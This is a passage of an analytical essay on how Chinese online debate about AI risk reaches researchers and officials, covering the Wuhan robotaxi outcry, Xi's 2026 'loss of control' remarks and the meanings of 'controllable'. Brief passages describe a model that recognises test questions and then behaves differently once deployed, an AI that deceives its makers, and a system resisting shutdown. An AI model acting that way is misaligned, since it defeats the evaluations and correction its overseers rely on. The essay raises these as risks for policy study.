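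What the institutes write for the public may also not reach it. The newsletters that retold *AI 2027* to a large audience had no help from the institutes. Technology company staff may have a better chance of being read, as Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek was in September 2026, because readers want to know what people inside the industry think.

### Readers who become researchers

Searches found no first-hand account by a Chinese alignment researcher who entered the field because of a Zhihu thread, a Bilibili video or a WeChat article. The closest evidence is that a few readers got in touch after the *Sanlian Life Week* interview, but nobody has reported whether any of them went on to do research.

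The senior scientists clearly didn't come this way. Zhang helped found Tsinghua's AI group in 1978. Zhou says he has thought about AGI since 2016, and he spent more than a decade at IBM before leading AI research at the online retailer JD.com. For younger people, universities are a more obvious route, and a student could learn about the alignment problem there without using Zhihu. Students at Peking University can take Yixin Zhu's *Large Language Models and Alignment*, and the university also has an LLM Safety Alignment Center that builds on the survey team's research. The lecture by Wang and colleagues begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people should be quite sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

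Some researchers may still have entered the field through the platforms. Their homepages usually list degrees and papers, and are unlikely to mention a Zhihu answer they read as teenagers. Some students may also have chosen an alignment course because of something they saw online. Concordia already tracks who publishes Chinese safety papers, so it could ask those researchers how they first heard of the subject.

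### Online debate and research agendas

The clearest cases of online writing influencing Chinese research involve posts in English. Elmgren suggests that Zhou may have taken the 45-degree idea from a blog post by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. The post appeared shortly before Zhou's speech and contained a similar graph, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other. However, the idea is simple enough that Zhou could have thought of it himself.

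The Peking University survey is stronger evidence. Its English version cites Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, who published much of their work on how advanced AI might become dangerous as posts on English-language forums. Elmgren adds that many younger Chinese researchers follow arguments about AI risk on X and other foreign platforms. The online discussion that matters to them may therefore be on sites that most Zhihu users can't easily see.

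No comparable example has turned up for Zhihu, Bilibili or WeChat. A reader of Elmgren's essay asked whether someone should create a WeChat version of the Alignment Forum, an English-language site where researchers criticise each other's ideas. The reader also checked a map of scientific papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which more than 10% of the papers were Chinese. The topics included attacks that fool AI systems, explanations of their decisions, and safe reinforcement learning. These are all established parts of machine learning, so researchers had good reasons to work on them without prompting from Chinese social media.

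On 30 September 2026, Concordia AI published an analysis of whether it is safe for China to release its best models openly, 17 days after Liu Shengyu's essay had started an argument about the same question. Speakers at Concordia's forum in Shanghai had already discussed open models in July, almost two months before the essay, so the analysis may not have been a response to it.

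## Whether online discussion reaches officials, and what they mean by control

At least once, an online argument about AI seems to have changed what Chinese officials worried about. In the summer of 2024, social media users complained that driverless taxis in Wuhan were taking drivers' jobs. People who advise the government on AI later told Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the outcry had made officials take the fear of job losses seriously.

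### The Wuhan robotaxis

Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes the public reaction to robotaxis in Wuhan, where the Chinese technology company Baidu was introducing them under the name 萝卜快跑 ("Radish Run"). In late June a local taxi company published a letter about its drivers' falling incomes. Most of it was about ride-hailing apps, but readers focused on the passages about robotaxis, which accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers (a Chinese idiom for taking away someone's living). About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously injured. Users disagreed about the accident, but the argument about rice bowls became a top trending topic.

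Robotaxis were still a small fraction of the city's cabs, which had an estimated 24,000 drivers, according to Fortune (2024). The anger over jobs was therefore mostly about what would happen if the fleet grew. Residents also complained that the cars drove too cautiously and caused traffic jams, and called them "silly radishes".

The most concrete reported consequence is that regulators stopped approving new robotaxis for several months from late 2024 to calm public feeling. This comes from *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, which names no source for the claim.

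Sheehan's evidence for a broader change in official thinking is that several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately gave him the same explanation at different times. This is good evidence that the policy community believes the explanation, but weaker evidence that it is true, because people in a small field may have heard it from each other.

He has also asked about a dozen such people to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. Jobs came sixth in early 2024, before the outcry, and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, and events other than the Wuhan outcry may also explain the change. Between the surveys, young people struggled to find work, employers cut salaries, and AI became much more capable. The first major policy document to call for "employment risk assessments" of AI came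 out in August 2025, more than a year after the taxi company's letter.

Sheehan also heard a different version, in which drivers organised a kind of strike by repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service was effectively paralysed. He searched for any record of this and found none. The story may be a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed the evidence unusually thoroughly. He gives it some credence because a brief row on social media seems too minor to have had such a large effect, while collective action over money reliably gets the Party's attention.

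Other accounts partly support this. The Star reports that Wuhan residents "protested", and ChinaTalk mentions scattered protests by drivers, "or something at least close to them". Neither describes the mass cancellations. If the strike did happen, officials may have been responding mainly to the drivers, and may have learned from the trending topic only how many people sympathised.

### How a complaint becomes a rule

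ChinaTalk describes how a complaint like this can lead to official action. Chinese workers can't vote a government out over AI, and the state-run unions can't lead strikes, but a grievance that attracts enough attention may change the tone of state media. Courts and arbitration panels then publicise a ruling as a "representative case" (典型案例), and regulators write guidance. Officials decide which disputes get this treatment, so a complaint needs their support as well as the public's.

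The treatment of automation fits the description. Xinhua, the state news agency, once compared people who feared self-driving cars to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. State outlets later began to treat the same fear as a legitimate problem for the government. In April 2026 a Hangzhou court ruled for a man whose employer had said AI could do his quality checks, tried to cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan, and fired him when he refused. The company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan.

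AI companions followed a similar path. State media promoted them as a promising industry until Shanghai authorities took action against an app called Dream Island (筑梦岛), whose bots produced sexual content harmful to minors. New national rules in 2026 limited how minors can use such services. Voice actors fit the pattern less well, because a Beijing court had already ruled against unauthorised copying in 2024, before they protested publicly against AI copies of their voices in March 2026.

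In two earlier cases Sheehan describes, a viral story in an online magazine helped shape China's first regulation on AI, and arguments about face-swapping apps first drew the Party's attention to deepfakes. His contacts say the CAC, the internet regulator, is especially responsive to online anger. Its staff oversee the deletion of posts, so they learn what people are upset about.

### Could fears about losing control follow the same route?

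In most of these cases somebody had a specific grievance. The man in Hangzhou could take his employer to court, and the voice actors could point to recordings. A Zhihu user who expects a superintelligence to kill everybody can't sue over a system that doesn't exist yet, and isn't part of a workforce that could strike over it.

Officials can take up a concern before anyone has been harmed. They began to worry about Wuhan's taxi drivers when most of the drivers still had their jobs. But the drivers were thousands of people in one city who shared an interest and could disrupt traffic. People who worry about misaligned AI are scattered and have no obvious way to put pressure on anyone. Sheehan's survey suggests that this worry is also less common among policy advisers. In 2026, jobs and misinformation finished far ahead of all the other options, including catastrophic risk.

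A second incident in Wuhan suggests that an accident could change this. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the street and stranded their passengers. Local police thought a system fault was the likely cause. According to The Star's unnamed sources, three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis in April, and regulators stopped issuing new permits. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since resumed issuing them.

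Regulators acted this time because machines had failed in public. The incident has little to do with alignment, since a stalled taxi isn't pursuing a goal of its own. But if an AI agent ignored its instructions and did visible damage in a Chinese city, people could name the victims and officials would have a reason to respond. They would probably deal with that kind of accident first. Somebody would still have to explain the argument that a far more capable system might hide its intentions.

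### The route through experts

Drawing on Sheehan's research, Duff suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking, a route that doesn't depend on public anger. He says writers for newsletters such as AI Era "may" therefore influence policymakers, for example by warning them that AGI could come soon and be hard to control. Duff shows that many people read these newsletters, but he doesn't identify a rule that started with one of their articles.

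There is better evidence that academics reach officials. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, traces the phrase 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". He believes it first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee at the science ministry. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who later joined Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk, chaired the committee. The phrase appeared in 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed, and Xi used it himself in July 2026.

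This is the clearest example of experts' words reaching top officials, but it doesn't show where the committee got the idea. Its members could have taken it from foreign writing on AI risk, or adapted "controllable", a word Chinese officials already liked.

Experts also meet the leadership in person. In January 2026, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, and made recommendations, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). But the subject was future industries, and the official summary is mostly about how to develop them.

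Some people have links to both the online discussion and the rule-makers. The advisers to a Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence (July 2026) include Duan Weiwen, one of the most prolific WeChat authors on AI ethics in 2020, and Fan Kefeng of the national institute for electronics standards. Their names on the list show at most that they were in contact, not that Fan changed a standard because of anything Duan wrote.

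This route suits worries about loss of control better than the route from Wuhan, because a committee can discuss a danger that hasn't harmed anyone. But it may also bypass the public discussion. Xue can ask Americans directly what they think about existential risk, so he doesn't need to learn it from a WeChat newsletter. The newsletters are more likely to matter to officials and company staff who don't follow the subject in English, and nobody has studied what those people read.

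### What the content standard controls

When officials write rules for AI, they often use "control" to mean control over content rather than alignment. The clearest example is the CAC's 2025 standard for generative AI, which lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". According to China Media Project, companies must create a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of content their service offers, and update it at least once a month. They must also file a model with the CAC before launching it.

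Sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, give some indication of what the tests cover. One tests whether the model identifies promoting human rights as something that can threaten state power. Others treat academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism", and bad foreign opinion of China as a possible threat to national security. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, cites a July 2026 report which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include such political requirements.

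Training a model to avoid forbidden answers is alignment in the narrow sense that the model does what its developer intends. The methods can be the same as those used to train a model not to help a poisoner, but the developers differ in whose values they put into the model. Zhipu's chatbot learned to deny that Taiwan ever democratised, which will not reassure anyone who thinks alignment should serve humanity as a whole.

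The test is also a poor check for loss of control because it measures only a model's answers to questions. A capable model that recognised the test questions could give every approved answer and still behave differently once it had access to a company's computers.

The people involved overlap more than the subjects do. Two scientists who contributed to the standard also wrote a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Scott Singer.

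### What Xi said in 2026

Xi called for AI laws and better monitoring of risks in April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). On 8 July 2026 he told a meeting of scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of technologies such as AI was increasingly evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it already is.

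Nine days later he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" that must always stay under human control. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems, and said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent 失控 (loss of control). He also encouraged open-source AI and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security, a clear reference to the United States.

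*Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, gives a fuller idea of what control might mean. It is dated 15 July and written under the pen name Wen Ping. Wen Ping warns that people may give up their own judgement and submit to algorithms, and that AI could decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question it. The essay draws on Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not come to dominate people, and blames Western thinking for the worship of technology. The proposed remedies include laws, ethics reviews, accountable companies and better public education.

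Wen Ping's essay contains very little about alignment. Wen Ping mainly fears that people will gradually hand over control because the algorithm is convenient. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the system takes control by deceiving its makers. A perfectly obedient AI could cause most of the harm the essay describes, and the remedies it proposes wouldn't necessarily catch a system that was lying.

In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, specialists disagreed about the speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, thought it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. She said he had raised the danger in January, when he was discussing future technologies in general. But she doubted that Chinese leaders share the concerns of alignment researchers, and read the *Qiushi* essay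 as a sign that their idea of human control is broader. She thought the best evidence that they do share those concerns was Xi's reference to risks "inherent" in AI, which could mean flaws in the models themselves.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" change in how Chinese leaders talk about AI safety. Safety used to come at the end of their speeches, when Chinese models lagged behind and the danger seemed distant. Now that the models are close to the best in the world, she argued, Beijing needs to show foreign governments that it takes their concerns seriously. She left open whether action would follow. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

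Arcesati's reading of the words is better supported, because nothing in the speech describes a system that deceives people or resists correction. Lu's point about their prominence still stands. The two readings also support different answers about who influenced Xi. If Lu is right, Xi talks about safety because Chinese AI has improved and foreigners are listening, so Zhihu need not have influenced him. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, similarly found that policy has moved between control and growth since 2017 as China's view of its own technology and economy changed.

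The promised emergency systems are another reason for caution. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on generative AI emergencies mainly covered harmful content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. An "emergency" could therefore be a chatbot giving a politically unacceptable answer about Taiwan.

### Where "controllable" overlaps with alignment

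Sheehan separates several uses of "controllable" (可控). In the 2010s officials used it loosely for the state's control over AI technology. Explicit references to humanity losing control appeared in the early 2020s, and more recently the word has also covered industrial machinery that goes wrong. The content standard and Wen Ping's essay each add another meaning, for a total of five.

| What people want to control | Example of failure | Would solving alignment help? |
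|---|---|---|
| The supply of technology | A foreign government cuts off chips or software | No |
| What AI says | A chatbot gives a politically forbidden answer | Yes, if the developer's aim is to follow the state's rules |
| Machines at work | A fleet of robotaxis stops in traffic | Sometimes, though many faults are ordinary breakdowns |
| People's dependence on AI | Managers stop questioning an algorithm's decisions | Very little, since an obedient system can also make people dependent |
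| AI that acts against people's wishes | A system resists being switched off | Yes, this is the central problem |

A single policy can serve several of these aims. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models, and says it isn't clear whether the motive is concern about alignment or fear of losing valuable technology.

### Words that writers can use

The vagueness is useful to anyone in China who wants to write about catastrophe. Sheehan expects people throughout the system to quote Xi in support of their own projects, from disputes over regulation to grant applications. He thinks the phrase "loss of control" (失控) could greatly help people working to prevent it. If an editor finds the subject alarming, an author can make a good case for it by quoting Xi on the need to prevent 失控.

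Five days after the speech, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) printed an interview about Xi's question of how people should get along with thinking machines. The interviewee, Zhu Konglin, said AI systems can now operate equipment by themselves and produce results that people can't fully predict. He called for a red line requiring AI to always serve people and never dominate them. His remarks are closer to alignment than anything in the *Qiushi* essay.

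The theme was acceptable before the speech as well. In March, China Daily ran an interview with a former vice-minister of science under the headline *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026). Marxist language offers another way to discuss the subject, though it can shift attention away from the fear of runaway AI. In an article that a Chinese university journal translated in 2026, Federico Cugurullo, a geographer in Dublin, argues that AI is still under human control, but that a few powerful interests hold that control without democratic consent.

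Officials also want to control how worried people get. *Science and Technology Daily*, the state newspaper that had retold the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, argued in a 2026 headline that AI must be controllable and "technological anxiety must also be controllable". According to Sheehan, the article told platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind. That message is about careers rather than extinction, but an editor could easily apply the headline to both kinds of anxiety.

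The official vocabulary suits some arguments about catastrophe better than others. A student could quote Xi on 失控, then give the Peking University survey's definition of controllability and explain why a system might resist being switched off. It would be harder to argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that nobody can control a superintelligence built with current methods. China Media Project reads the official message in 2026 as a promise that the Party will make AI beneficial, safe and fair for everyone in China. An article that makes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument contradicts that promise, even if it never mentions the Party.
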